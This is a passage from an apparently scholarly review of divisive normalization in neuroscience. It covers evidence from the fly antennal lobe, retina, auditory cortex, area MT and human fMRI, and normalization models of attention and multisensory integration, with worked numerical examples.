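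In this model, a neuron's place in the network largely determines how strongly it normalizes. The result concerns how neurons beyond V1 combine separate stimuli, so it does not conflict with the evidence that masking in V1 begins in the thalamus. It means that inhibition can determine the differences between neurons even when much of the average effect comes from the input.

### Response variability as a test

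A neuron's response to the same grating varies from one presentation to the next, and stimuli that suppress the average response often reduce this variability too. A circuit model should account for both effects, but very different models can, so these effects alone don't show which model is correct.

Division alone can make responses steadier as the stimulus gets stronger. Suppose that σ² averages 400 but fluctuates by 100 because of activity unrelated to the stimulus. When the pool contributes 400 to the denominator, the fluctuation changes the total by 12.5%. When the pool contributes 6,400, it changes the total by only 1.5%. In the supralinear network, a stronger stimulus increases inhibitory feedback, which damps fluctuations. Steadier voltage could even cause what looks like division. Many inputs to V1 neurons are too weak to reach threshold without random changes in voltage, so if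 high contrast makes the voltage steadier, the neuron fires less.

Robbe Goris and colleagues concluded in a 2024 review that several types of model predict that responses smaller than the sum will often also be less variable. Finding both effects together therefore does little to distinguish the models.

Variability that neurons share may be more informative. Song and colleagues analysed recordings from V1, V4 and MT and found that neurons with similar normalization indices tended to fluctuate together more than neurons with different ones, even among pairs whose tuning was equally similar. Their model reproduced this pattern. Versions with weak recurrent connections hardly reproduced it, and neither did a version in which waves of activity swept across the network. These comparisons favour strong recurrent connections, but they covered only variants of one network, and a model in which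 the shared fluctuations came from the thalamus might reproduce the pattern equally well.

### Different causes for masking and surround suppression

The time course and tuning of the two effects also suggest separate origins. Suppression by a mask inside the receptive field begins almost without delay, hardly depends on the mask's orientation, and adapts little, all of which are properties of geniculate cells. Surround suppression starts later, depends on orientation, and weakens with adaptation, as expected if it came from V1 neurons or later areas. Similarly, in human perception, a superimposed mask immediately makes a pattern harder to see at almost any orientation, whereas the effect of a surround comes slightly later and depends on whether its orientation matches the pattern's.

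The best-supported cause of masking is the combination of nonlinear responses before the cortex and the spike threshold. The cortex also makes an adjustment, which seems larger in cats than in mice. The effect of a mask shown to the other eye needs a separate explanation, because signals from the two eyes first meet in the cortex. Surround suppression probably involves connections within V1 and feedback from later areas, in proportions that may differ between species and layers. The source of contrast saturation is less clear. Saturation begins in the retina and thalamus and persists both under gabazine and during cooling of V2 and V3, but in cats its strength depends on a neuron's position in the cortical map.

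One equation can describe all three effects, but they don't seem to share a single cause. If two effects in the same small area of cortex can follow the same equation for different reasons, a good fit elsewhere in the brain is weak evidence about the circuit there.

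## Recordings in other senses and species

The important questions about each system outside V1 are which signal supplies the drive and which the divisor, what the experimenters measured, and whether anyone interfered with the supposed mechanism. Physiologists have answered all of these questions best for the fruit fly's sense of smell.

### The fruit fly's antennal lobe

Each of a fly's odour receptor neurons carries one type of receptor, and all the neurons of one type send their fibres to the same glomerulus, a small knot of synapses in the antennal lobe. There they excite projection neurons, which pass the signal on. Each projection neuron takes direct input from a single glomerulus, while local inhibitory neurons link the glomeruli. The driving input and the input from the normalization pool therefore reach the projection neuron by different routes, and an experimenter can change one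 without the other by choosing the right odours.

In *Divisive Normalization in Olfactory Population Codes*, Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson (2010) found "private" odours, each of which activates only one type of receptor neuron. Their "public" odour, pentyl acetate, activates many types, but not those that feed VM7 and DL5, the two glomeruli they studied most closely. This public odour corresponds to the mask in a V1 experiment. They also recorded from the receptor neurons, so they could measure the drive in spikes per second, whereas modellers of V1 usually have to calculate it from the image.

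With a private odour alone, the firing rate P of the projection neurons followed

P = R_max D^1.5 / (σ^1.5 + D^1.5)

Here D is the firing rate of the receptor neurons, and R_max is the highest response. Three of the four glomeruli they tested gave very similar curves. They then mixed pentyl acetate with the private odour for VM7 at various concentrations, making 20 stimuli in all. The public odour lowered the response of the VM7 projection neurons, and did so more at higher concentrations. The results fitted

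P = R_max D^1.5 / (σ^1.5 + s^1.5 + D^1.5)

where s grows with the concentration of the public odour.

In the recordings, adding the public odour reduced responses to dilute private odours proportionally more than responses to concentrated ones, in both DL5 and VM7. The equation above predicts this pattern. With R_max = 100, σ = 10 and s = 20, adding the public odour lowers the response to a weak drive of 10 from 50 to about 21, a loss of 59%, but the response to a strong drive of 100 only from 97 to 89, a loss of 8%. If inhibition instead scaled down the cell's whole output, which would amount to lowering R_max, both responses would fall by the same proportion. Two subtractive models also fitted the recordings worse than the equation did.

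To find out what s depends on, Olsen and colleagues measured a voltage in the antenna that rises in proportion to the total firing of the receptor neurons. They found that s was proportional to this total, with a steeper slope for VM7 than for DL5. Strong firing in a single other receptor type, at about 100 spikes per second, suppressed VM7 only weakly, as expected if each type contributes a small share to a broad pool. The pool differs slightly from Heeger's because the fly equation raises the total to the power of 1.5 after summing, whereas Heeger's equation raises each drive to a power before summing.

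In the hardest test, Olsen and colleagues kept all the constants fixed and predicted a projection neuron's responses to odours they had not used in the fitting. They based each prediction on two measurements, the firing of the neuron's own receptor neurons and the total activity. The predictions accounted for 95% of the variance in VM7 and 87% in DL5. Few results in V1 are this strong, because modellers there have seldom measured both the drive and the pool. The predictions do not show exactly which glomeruli belong to the pool. Models that pooled only some of the glomeruli also fitted well, because an odour that strongly excites one receptor type tends to excite many.

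### What blocking inhibition did in the fly

Olsen and colleagues then applied two drugs that together block GABA-A and GABA-B receptors. The public odour no longer suppressed VM7, and the response to the mixture became statistically indistinguishable from the response to the private odour alone. In cat V1, by contrast, blocking GABA-A receptors near a cell did not change masking.

The drugs did not change how VM7 responded to its private odour alone, so the response still saturated. Olsen and colleagues attribute this saturation to synapses that weaken with use and to the short pause a neuron needs between spikes. This changes the meaning of the equation. In Heeger's model, the term D^n appears in the denominator because each cell belongs to its own pool, so saturation and masking have the same cause. In the fly, D^1.5 describes a limit within each glomerulus, and only s^1.5 describes inhibition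 by the pool. An experimenter who measured only how responses level off would therefore have learned nothing about normalization there. (A fourth glomerulus, DM1, had an unusually shallow curve that became steeper under the drugs, so GABA probably also acts there without a public odour.)

The inhibition acts mainly on the terminals of the receptor neurons. *Slow presynaptic mechanisms that mediate adaptation in the olfactory pathway of Drosophila* reports that GABA-B receptors on these terminals mediate the inhibition by changing the terminals' calcium responses. Because the inhibition acts before the signal saturates, it takes a stronger input to reach the maximum response, but the maximum itself is not lowered, as in the recordings. The same paper reports that a slower adaptation of the projection neurons did not depend on GABA. This adaptation also adjusts gain, but it does so according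 to the recent strength of a cell's own input, so it is easy to mistake for normalization in an experiment without a separate mask.

A simulation of the whole antennal lobe, based on the responses of 24 receptor types to 176 stimuli, suggests that inhibition makes the responses of different glomeruli less correlated. Without inhibition, strong odours excited nearly all glomeruli, so the average correlation between them was 0.41; inhibition reduced it to 0.09. This reduction disappeared when Olsen and colleagues shuffled the odours so that inhibition no longer grew with the input. *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity* (Prisco, Deimel and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single inhibitory cell seems to have a similar effect in the calyx of the mushroom body, the next stage of the pathway.

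### Why an insect counts for more than another cortical area

Finding normalization in another cortical area adds only limited support for a canonical computation, because the area may receive its input from V1 and simply pass on responses that V1 neurons have already normalized. Even cortical areas without such a link share cell types, a layered structure and an evolutionary history, so normalization in all of them could reflect a single peculiarity of cortical wiring. The same applies to other mammals. Song and colleagues note that in macaques, cats and tree shrews, the response to two stimuli together falls well short of the sum of the responses to each alone, but all three inherited a visual cortex from a common ancestor.

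The last common ancestor of flies and monkeys lived more than 500 million years ago and almost certainly had no cortex. The fly's antennal lobe also processes smell rather than vision, and its mechanism does not explain masking in V1. Division either evolved more than once or was conserved while the mechanisms that carry it out changed. Both possibilities favour the view that the same computation recurs in different circuits. Louie and Glimcher (2019) draw this conclusion from the wider literature, arguing that evolution has conserved the algorithm rather than any particular biological implementation.

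A comparison between the fly and the vertebrate olfactory bulb would be less informative. *Short-Term Plasticity Regulates Both Divisive Normalization and Adaptive Responses in Drosophila* notes that in both groups a receptor neuron typically carries one type of receptor, and that neurons of the same type converge on the same glomerulus. Adding a second odour can suppress responses in the vertebrate bulb too, but no single interneuron there can connect all the glomeruli, so any normalization pool is probably local.

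Good fits in many systems outside V1 are weaker evidence that normalization is canonical than their number suggests. Olsen and colleagues already knew the equation from V1 when they tested it in the fly. They tested rival models fairly, but not everyone who borrows the equation does, and researchers who find that it fits badly may be less likely to publish.

### Light adaptation in the retina

Light levels vary by a factor of about ten billion between a dark night and a sunny day. Within a single scene they usually vary far less, though still by more than a factor of ten. Photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells of the retina, cope with this by adjusting their sensitivity to the background. Physiologists measured the responses of a turtle's cone photoreceptor to lights of different intensity, and the results fit

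R = γ I / (σ + I_m + I)

where I is the intensity of the light and I_m that of the background. Brightening the background moves the response curve to the right on a logarithmic axis, just as a mask does in V1.

If the background is much brighter than σ, the response depends almost entirely on the ratio of I to I_m. A light of 120 units on a background of 100 and a light of 12,000 on a background of 10,000 each evoke about 55% of the maximum response. When I is close to I_m, the response is close to γ(1/2 + C/4), where C = (I − I_m)/I_m is the local contrast. Division therefore makes the response a measure of contrast, which stays the same when a cloud dims the whole scene.

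The evidence that this equation describes light adaptation is strong, but the underlying computation may not be the same as in divisive normalization. A photoreceptor makes much of the adjustment through chemical feedback inside the cell, so the divisor partly reflects the light that cell has recently received. Light adaptation counts as divisive normalization only if the pool can consist of one cell's past inputs instead of the activity of many neurons.

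### Contrast gain control in the retina and thalamus

Later cells in the retina adjust to contrast as well as to light, and the adjustment grows stronger in subsequent stages. Responses in the lateral geniculate nucleus fit

R = γ Σ_i w_i C_i / (σ + √(Σ_k α_k C_k²))

The drive is a weighted sum of local contrasts over the receptive field, usually with opposite signs in the centre and surround. The weights α_k cover a larger region. If they add up to 1 and contrast averages zero, the square root is the standard deviation of contrast across that region.

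The equation explains why geniculate responses saturate for large gratings but not for small ones. Suppose σ is 10%, a small grating covers 4% of the pool, weighted by α, and a large one covers all of it. The standard deviation of a grating that fills the pool is its contrast divided by √2. Raising the contrast from 50% to 100% then increases the response to the small grating by 41%, but the response to the large one by only 12%.

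Other kinds of suppression could have similar effects. In *Filter-based models of suppression in retinal ganglion cells*, Shahidi, Rozenblit and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of suppression in models of ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons. They recorded from 607 of these cells in axolotls, 335 in mice and 370 in marmosets while the brightness of the whole screen flickered at random. Every model used a filter to turn recent brightness into excitation. One model then subtracted the output of a second filter, another divided the excitation by a signal derived from a second filter's output, and a third fed the model's own spikes back as suppression. A fourth model, included for comparison, had no suppression.

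Each kind of suppression improved predictions for most cells on flicker held back from training. The subtractive model was best for 46% of cells, the divisive model for 42%, and the feedback model for 12%. The subtractive and divisive models had the same number of free parameters, so neither had an advantage in flexibility. Subtraction was clearly better for slow cells in the axolotl. Some of these cells fired when suppression lifted, even though their excitation was near zero. Division does not explain this well, because changing the divisor has little effect on the result when the numerator is near zero.

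The models differed more when tested on a new kind of stimulus. Shahidi and colleagues trained them on random flicker, then tested them on marmoset responses to a regular flicker whose contrast rose from 0 to 100%. The divisive model made useful predictions over the widest range of contrasts because it cut off responses at high contrast, where other models predicted responses that were too large and lasted too long. It also made useful predictions over the widest range of frequencies, although the subtractive model did better at the lowest ones. In many of the cells that the divisive model fitted best, suppression lagged excitation by a few tens of milliseconds, which would produce a burst at stimulus onset like the one in Heeger's V1 model.

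These results support division as a description of how ganglion cells handle changes in contrast, but not as a rule for all suppression in the retina. The experiment could not test whether the divisor pools signals across space, because the whole screen had the same brightness at any moment. The divisor was calculated by filtering the stimulus, not measured from the activity of other neurons, and the experiment did not manipulate any mechanism.

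### Auditory cortex

Sound also has contrast, which is how much its level in each frequency band varies around the average. In 2011, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues studied how contrast affects neurons in the auditory cortex of ferrets. They described each neuron by its drive, a weighted sum of recent sound levels at different frequencies, and by a curve relating that drive to its firing rate. The curve was steeper when the contrast was low. This higher gain partly compensated for the smaller changes in the sound.

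The same drive evoked different responses at the two contrasts, so a limit on the neuron's own firing cannot explain the change in gain. The contrast of sounds near the neuron's preferred frequency had the largest effect, and more distant frequencies contributed less. This resembles the tuned pools that Burg and colleagues found in V1. The gain changed over about a tenth of a second.

The results show that gain depends on contrast, and division describes this dependence well. The recordings relate gain to the sound and not to the activity of other cells, so they cannot show whether a pool of cortical neurons supplies the divisor. Synapses that weaken with use, or adjustments at earlier stages of hearing, could have a similar effect.

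Some later auditory work starts from the normalization equation. *Behavioral engagement facilitates auditory neuron responses beyond their receptive fields* adapts normalization models of attention and multisensory integration, fixing the exponent at 2 and the semi-saturation constant at 32. This is a reasonable way to explore what normalization could produce, but it shouldn't count as another independent discovery of normalization in hearing.

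### The motion area MT

The middle temporal area (MT) of the monkey cortex specializes in visual motion. It receives signals from V1 both directly and through other areas, and its receptive fields can be ten times as wide as those in V1. Some MT neurons respond to the direction a whole pattern moves, whereas V1 neurons respond to the motion of its separate edges or stripes. Heeger, Simoncelli and Movshon showed that a second stage with the same architecture as the V1 model could turn the V1 responses into these MT responses. If their model is right, the cortex applies the same computation twice along one pathway.

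In a recording from MT, normalization in MT itself is hard to distinguish from normalization inherited from V1. Suppose two patterns, one of 80% contrast and one of 20%, are superimposed, and V1 neurons follow the normalization equation with σ = 20%, n = 2 and γ = 100. Presented alone, the patterns evoke 94 and 50 spikes per second in the V1 neurons that prefer them. Presented together, they evoke 89 and 6. An MT neuron that only sums its inputs will therefore respond almost entirely to the stronger pattern, and its responses will look normalized even though it performs no division.

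The two patterns can be far enough apart to lie outside each other's V1 pools and still fall within one MT receptive field. The MT neuron would then receive inputs of 94 and 50. Recordings from macaques are consistent with this. When two patches of moving dots overlapped, MT neurons responded mainly to the one with higher contrast, even if its dots moved less coherently. When the patches were apart, the higher-contrast patch no longer dominated, so this part of the competition probably takes place before MT.

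Separated stimuli also interact in MT. Hilary Heuer and Kenneth Britten placed two stimuli at different positions in the receptive fields of 39 MT neurons, both moving in the preferred direction, and varied their contrasts independently. The neurons combined the two stimuli differently at contrasts below about 30% than at contrasts above 40%. *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses* tested a normalization model against these data by simulating 100 neurons. Local normalization in V1 would not make distant stimuli interact, so the interaction seems to require division in MT.

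Division by the activity of other MT neurons is only one possible explanation for how MT cells respond to pairs of separated stimuli. In *Modeling Spatial Integration and Normalization Underlying Motion Processing in Receptive Fields*, Yao (2023) built a model in which each MT cell receives V1 input from 72 locations for each direction of motion. Adding the inputs linearly could not explain the responses. Dividing by the activity of neighbouring MT cells could, but it gave the model cells unrealistic receptive fields. A nonlinear combination of each cell's inputs, which gave strong inputs disproportionate weight, explained the responses without this problem. Surround suppression in V1 also contributed. Yao concludes that normalization among MT neurons is the less likely explanation, but this conclusion comes from simulations and depends on how the model is wired.

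New recordings point in a similar direction. *Neuronal normalization in monkey MT is an intensity-weighted average* (2025) examined how normalization changes when stimuli lie away from the centre of the receptive field, and found that existing models performed poorly. The recordings fit better if each stimulus has an intensity equal to its contrast multiplied by the neuron's sensitivity at that location. For two stimuli, the rule amounts to

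R = (I₁R₁ + I₂R₂ + I₀R₀) / (I₁ + I₂ + I₀)

Here I₁ and I₂ are the intensities of the two stimuli, and R₁ and R₂ are the responses they would evoke at unlimited intensity. I₀ and R₀ stand for the unknown inputs that keep the neuron firing when there is no stimulus. I₀ replaces the semi-saturation constant σ, and I₀R₀ replaces the baseline term β.

Suppose that R₁ = 100, R₂ = 10, R₀ = 5 and I₀ = 10, and that both stimuli have 50% contrast. At the centre, where the sensitivity is 1, adding the second stimulus lowers the response by 40%, from 84 to 50. Near the edge, where the sensitivity is 0.2, it lowers the response by only 27%, from 53 to 38. A preferred stimulus also needs more contrast near the edge to raise the neuron's response halfway from its resting rate to its maximum, 50% compared with 10% at the centre. The recordings show both stronger normalization at sensitive locations and higher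 contrast sensitivity near the centre.

This finding bears on whether MT inherits its normalization from V1. Two MT neurons with different receptive fields can respond to the same pair of stimuli, which evokes the same V1 activity whichever neuron the experimenter records. If the normalization depends on each MT neuron's own sensitivity, some of it must arise where V1 signals converge on that neuron or later. Dividing the responses of all nearby MT neurons by one shared signal would not produce these differences between neurons either. Yao's nonlinear combination of inputs could, although nobody has shown which synapses or cells would perform it.

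Cherian's (2026) dissertation, *Divisive Normalization in Monkey Middle Temporal Cortex*, develops the same rule and concludes that, if spontaneous activity counts as an input like any other, normalization operates all the time, not only when stimuli compete. It also reports that shared fluctuations in the firing of MT neurons vary with the strength of their normalization, as they do in V4. A neuron's direction tuning determines whether the correlation is positive or negative, and the size of its response determines how strong the correlation is. These results extend the relationship to MT, but they do not show that normalization causes the fluctuations. Testing that would mean manipulating a candidate circuit in MT, which has not yet been done.

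### Human brain imaging

Functional MRI can test the equation throughout the human visual cortex. Researchers describe each small volume of brain by its population receptive field, the part of the visual field that drives it. In the simplest model, the response is proportional to the overlap between the stimulus and a bell-shaped region. But some volumes respond less when the stimulus extends into the surround, and others have responses that grow more slowly with stimulus size than the model predicts. Researchers had explained these departures with separate models.

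Marco Aqil, Tomas Knapen and Serge Dumoulin proposed in 2021 that one normalization equation could explain both:

R = (aA₁ + b) / (cA₂ + d) − b/d

A₁ is the overlap of the stimulus with a bell-shaped region that supplies the drive, and A₂ is the overlap of the stimulus with a wider region that supplies the divisor. The constants a and c weight the two overlaps, while b and d keep the numerator and denominator above zero. The final term makes the response zero when the screen is blank.

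With a = 10 and the other constants equal to 1, a stimulus that gives A₁ = 1 and A₂ = 0.5 evokes a response of 6.3. Extending the stimulus so that A₂ becomes 2 lowers the response to 2.7. A stimulus that falls only in the outer region, with A₁ = 0 and A₂ = 1, gives −0.5, which is below the resting level. With other constants, the response levels off without falling. Aqil and colleagues found that this model outperformed the existing ones and that its constants varied systematically between visual areas. The fact that one equation can replace two separate models is good evidence that it describes the responses well, but weaker evidence about the underlying circuits, because signals from different neurons and the blood flow can also add up nonlinearly.

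In *Normalization based population receptive field model captures fMRI response changes*, Ahn, Gross and Merriam (2026) tested whether a divisive model holds up when conditions change. They scanned people watching moving bars of three widths, and the model captured how suppression changed with width. It also reproduced the higher baseline and surround suppression that an earlier study had reported after brain stimulation. This comes closer to a manipulation than most human work does, but the stimulation did not target the divisor, so the result cannot isolate a mechanism.

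In delayed normalization models, the divisor reflects recent activity, and a single decay constant sets how quickly the influence of that activity fades. Park, Knapen and Ling (2026), in *Dynamic scaling of temporal normalization in human early visual cortices*, showed people gratings for eight durations between 33 milliseconds and 4.2 seconds. The standard model predicted responses in V1, V2 and V3 to the brief gratings, but for those lasting more than about a second, it underestimated how far the response fell short of simple addition. Letting the decay constant grow with duration as a power law corrected the fit. This change is plausible, since neural adaptation also works over many timescales, but it adds another adjustable parameter to a model that already has several.

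### How the systems compare

The table has separate ratings for the evidence for division and the evidence for a mechanism, because several systems have much more evidence for one than for the other.

| System | What divides what | Signature | Known mechanism | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly antennal lobe | Total receptor activity divides the input from one receptor type | A public odour shifts the response curve; the equation predicts responses to new odours | GABA inhibition, mainly on receptor nerve terminals; blocking it abolishes masking | Strong for both division and mechanism, though from two glomeruli |
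| Photoreceptors | Background light divides local light | Brighter backgrounds shift the response curve | Largely chemical feedback within the cell | Strong for division, but not by a pool of neurons |
| Retinal ganglion cells and lateral geniculate nucleus | Contrast over a wider region divides local contrast | Large gratings saturate the response; a divisive model generalizes across contrasts | Unsettled | Moderate for division, since subtraction predicts responses to random flicker about as well; weak for mechanism |
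| Auditory cortex | Recent sound contrast divides the weighted sound levels | Gain falls as contrast rises | Unidentified in the 2011 recordings | Moderate for division, weak for a neural pool |
| Area MT | The total intensity of all inputs divides their weighted sum | Responses to pairs approach an average that depends on position | Unknown; perhaps the combination of inputs at each MT cell, plus division in V1 | Strong for averaging, weak for mechanism |
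| Human visual cortex | Stimulation of a wider region divides stimulation of a narrower one | One model captures both surround suppression and slow growth with stimulus size | Unknown | Moderate for division, weak for mechanism |

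## Attention, combined senses and the value of choices

Olsen and colleagues could measure both the drive to a fly's projection neuron and its normalization pool. Nobody has done this for attention, for the merging of two senses, or for the value of a reward. An experimenter can set the task and the stimuli, but has to infer how strongly the animal attends to a stimulus or how much it wants a reward. Researchers therefore have even more freedom than in V1 to adjust a normalization model until it fits the data.

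### Attention as a change in the drive

A monkey can keep its eyes on one spot while attending to another, and neurons whose receptive fields cover the attended spot usually fire more. Physiologists disagreed for years about the form of this increase. In some experiments, attention worked like added contrast, shifting the neuron's response curve to the left along the contrast axis and making little difference once the response had levelled off. This is called contrast gain. In other experiments, attention multiplied the response by a similar factor at all contrasts, which is called response gain.

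Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, proposed that a single model can produce both. Each neuron's drive is multiplied by an attentional gain before the division:

R_j = γ A_j D_j / (σ + Σ_k α_jk A_k D_k)

The gain A_j is 1 for neurons that attention does not affect and greater than 1 for the rest. Reynolds and Heeger call the pattern of gains across the population the attention field. It can be narrow or broad in space, and it can favour one orientation or direction of motion. Because attention acts before the division, it strengthens both the neuron's own drive and the part of the pool that the attention field covers. The balance between these effects depends on the sizes of the stimulus and the attention field.

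If the stimulus is small and attention is broad, attention multiplies everything that the stimulus excites by the same gain g. For a grating of contrast c,

R = γ g c / (σ + g c) = γ c / (σ/g + c)

This is the original contrast curve with a smaller semi-saturation constant. If the stimulus also fills the surround and attention covers only the receptive field, the surround's share of the pool gets no boost:

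R = γ g c / (σ + g c + k c)

Here k is the weight of the surround, as in the equation for surround suppression. The table gives the responses for γ = 100, σ = 20%, g = 2 and k = 1.

| Contrast | Small stimulus, unattended | Small stimulus, broad attention | Large stimulus, unattended | Large stimulus, narrow attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 33 (+67%) | 17 | 29 (+71%) |
| 20% | 50 | 67 (+33%) | 33 | 50 (+50%) |
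| 80% | 80 | 89 (+11%) | 44 | 62 (+38%) |

Attending broadly to the small stimulus has the same effect as doubling its contrast. The response can never exceed 100 with or without attention, so the benefit of attention fades as contrast rises. With the large stimulus, narrow attention raises the maximum response from 50 to 67, and the benefit remains substantial at high contrast. Attention scales the response only approximately in this case because the attended neurons also belong to the normalization pool. If they made up a negligible part of it, attention would leave the denominator unchanged and double the response at every contrast.

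The model also explains how attention can lower a neuron's response without any gain below 1. Suppose two stimuli of 40% contrast lie within one receptive field, and the neuron could fire at up to 100 spikes per second for the preferred stimulus and up to 10 for the other. With σ = 20%, the pair evokes 44 spikes per second. Doubling the drive from the preferred stimulus raises this to 60. Doubling the drive from the nonpreferred one lowers it to 34, because that stimulus adds much more to the pool than to the neuron's own drive. Recordings from several visual areas show changes in these directions when a monkey shifts its attention between two stimuli. An earlier model by Geoffrey Boynton applied the attentional gain after normalization and needed gains below 1 to produce such reductions.

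### How well the model explains the earlier experiments

Two experiments in area V4 illustrate the disagreement that Reynolds and Heeger wanted to resolve. In 2000, Reynolds, Pasternak and Desimone found mostly contrast gain in 39 neurons. In 2006, Williford and Maunsell found that attention raised responses by about 80% at low contrast and about 20% at high contrast, which is neither pure contrast gain nor pure response gain. The gratings were small compared with the receptive fields in the first experiment but filled them in the second. The monkeys may also have attended more narrowly in the second experiment, because they had to move their eyes accurately to the target, whereas in the first they released a lever when it appeared.

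Simulations with different stimulus and attention field sizes produced curves like those from both experiments. Reynolds and Heeger say that they did not fit the model to the data but adjusted its parameters until the results looked similar. They also had to add baseline activity, only part of which attention could change. The experiments did differ in stimulus size, but nobody had measured the attention fields. A modeller who can choose the attention field after seeing the results can reproduce contrast gain, response gain or any mixture of the two. This is the same flexibility objection raised for V1, except that the adjustable quantity is an unobserved mental state instead of an exponent.

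The freedom to choose the attention field also helps the model account for tuning curves. Attention to a place multiplied the orientation tuning curves of V4 neurons without narrowing them, while attention to a direction of motion sharpened the direction tuning of MT neurons. The model produces the first result when its attention field is not selective for direction, and the second when it is. The monkeys' tasks at least constrain the choice here, because in the MT experiment the animal always attended outside the receptive field and only the attended feature changed.

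Data on attention also do not determine the form of the normalization. *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses* describes a similar model, developed for MT in the same year, in which each stimulus's contribution to the normalization grows with contrast along an exponential curve. The hyperbolic ratio used for V1 explained 95.3% of the variance in the neurons' mean responses, and the exponential explained 94.9% with one parameter fewer. The recordings therefore supported a weighted average of the two inputs but did not show which curve sets the weights.

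### Tests of the attention model in people

Reynolds and Heeger's main prediction was that changing the sizes of the stimulus and the attention field should turn contrast gain into response gain. Katrin Herrmann and colleagues tested this in people in 2010. They varied the size of the gratings and changed the size of the attention field by making the target's position more or less uncertain. Attention improved performance by contrast gain when the gratings were small and attention was broad, and by response gain when the gratings were large and attention was narrow. Brain scans confirmed that uncertainty about the position had widened the attention field. This is better evidence than the simulations because the model preceded the experiment and the experimenters controlled both sizes on which the prediction depends.

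*Effects of visual short-term memory load and attentional demand* reports a similar change with a different manipulation. People judged patterns of various contrasts while holding more or fewer items in memory. When they were uncertain where the pattern would appear, memory load changed the contrast they needed to see it but not their best performance. When a cue showed them where to look, load changed their best performance. These results agree with the model if a memory task takes attention away from the pattern, which is the paper's preferred explanation over competition for sensory resources.

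Other results agree with the model but are weak tests of it. *Frequency-dependent modulation of foveal contrast sensitivity by fine-scale exogenously triggered attention* examined attention drawn by a sudden cue at the centre of gaze, and found both contrast gain and response gain. The normalization model allows this mixture, but it also allows either effect alone. Such an experiment is informative only if it establishes the relative size of the attention field independently of the gain that size is meant to explain.

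These human studies measure performance, which depends on many neurons at once, and a population's average response may differ from those of its individual neurons. *Differing effects of attention in single-units and populations* simulates neurons with varied tuning for orientation and position, and attributes much of the difference between single-cell and population measurements to this variation in tuning. A gain change in human performance is therefore compatible with the model, but it cannot show that the neurons most responsive to the stimulus changed in the same way.

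### Attention in macaque V1

If attention works through normalization, it should also strongly affect the neurons that a surround strongly suppresses. Recordings from MT showed this relation when the monkey moved its attention between two stimuli in one receptive field, and Song and colleagues take it as a hint that attention and normalization share a mechanism. But the correlation could have other causes, so the better test is to fit models with and without a shared mechanism to the same cells.

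Sanayei, Herrero and colleagues (2015), in *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1*, recorded from 105 neurons in two monkeys. The animals watched for a faint patch of light on a dark bar. This bar was either in the neuron's receptive field or on the other side of the screen. It appeared alone or among 20 other bars, at 12 orientations. The surrounding bars lowered the neurons' firing and attention raised it.

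The correlations between the two effects were inconsistent. Sanayei and colleagues measured the effect of attention with and without the surrounding bars, and the effect of the surround with attention on and away from the receptive field, which gave four comparisons. For the preferred orientation, two of the correlations were clearly positive (0.43 and 0.31), one was zero and one was slightly negative (−0.17, not statistically reliable), whereas a shared mechanism should have made all four positive.

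They then compared 18 models. In every model, the surround suppressed the neuron by division. The models differed in whether attention multiplied the response or added to it, whether it also entered the denominator, and how widely it spread. Two criteria that penalize extra parameters gave nearly the same ranking. In 69 of the 105 cells, the best model left attention out of the denominator, and in 59 of these, attention added to the numerator. The simplest version of the shared-mechanism hypothesis, which fixed the strength of attention across all cells and let only the strength of normalization vary, did worst.

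The experiment used only one contrast, so it could not test for the shift or scaling of the contrast curve on which Reynolds and Heeger's argument rests, and σ had to be assumed (other values led to the same conclusion). A model in which attention multiplied responses without entering the denominator explained 94.1% of the variance in the average responses, and the additive model explained 96.4%. The averages therefore barely distinguished the two models, and either would have seemed an excellent fit if tested alone.

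Ghose and Maunsell had found a similar result in V4, where attention seemed to act through normalization in fewer than 40% of the neurons. In MT, a normalization model described the data well. The tasks differed because V1 receptive fields are too small to hold two separate stimuli. Normalization may matter most when stimuli compete inside one receptive field. Human performance follows the model's predictions about size fairly well, but in the two areas where researchers compared mechanisms cell by cell, most neurons' responses could be explained without including attention in the divisor.

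### Combining vision with balance

The dorsal part of the medial superior temporal area (MSTd) helps monkeys sense their own movement. Its neurons respond both to the visual motion an animal sees as it moves and to vestibular signals from the inner ear. Many respond most strongly to a particular heading. When both signals are present, an MSTd neuron's response is close to a weighted sum of its responses to each alone. But in recordings from 2008, the weights changed with the quality of the visual signal. When more of the dots on the screen moved coherently, the visual weight rose and the vestibular weight fell. This was puzzling because it seemed to require a neuron's synapses to be readjusted whenever the scene changed.

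Ohshiro, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2011), in *A normalization model of multisensory integration*, showed that no readjustment is necessary. In their model, each neuron has fixed weights d₁ and d₂ for the two senses, and its drive is

D = d₁ I₁ + d₂ I₂

where I₁ and I₂ are the two inputs. The neuron raises its drive to a power n and divides it by σ^n plus the average of D^n over all the multisensory neurons. With n = 1 and a few simplifications, the apparent weights of the two cues are

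w_vest = (σ + k c_vest) / (σ + k(c_vest + c_vis))

w_vis = (σ + k c_vis) / (σ + k(c_vest + c_vis))

Here c_vest and c_vis are the strengths of the vestibular and visual cues, and k measures how strongly they excite the pool. The weights have the same form as those Busse and colleagues found for two gratings in cat V1, with senses in place of orientations. With σ = 20, k = 1 and a vestibular cue of 50, raising the visual cue from 25 to 100 lowers the vestibular weight from 0.74 to 0.41 and raises the visual weight from 0.47 to 0.71, although d₁ and d₂ stay the same.

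Simulated neurons with n = 2 reproduced the trend in the MSTd recordings. Ohshiro and colleagues point out that the trend depends mainly on response saturation, so other models with a saturating output could produce it too. The changing weights are thus consistent with normalization but don't rule out these other models.

### Why strong cues gain less from each other

The model also addresses an older finding, the principle of inverse effectiveness: combining two weak cues enhances a neuron's response more than combining two strong ones. For this, Ohshiro and colleagues used data from the superior colliculus of cats, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes and head and whose neurons combine sights and sounds. They did not test the principle in MSTd.

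Suppose that every neuron weights the two senses equally, with n = 2, σ = 20 and γ = 100. A cue of strength 5 in one sense evokes about 6 spikes per second, and two such cues, one in each sense, evoke 20, which is 1.7 times the sum of the separate responses. At strength 80, one cue evokes 94 spikes per second and two evoke 98, about half the sum. Weak cues reinforce each other because the combined input is squared, but division limits the response to strong cues, so a second one adds little. With n = 1, the response to two weak cues would be close to the sum and never above it.

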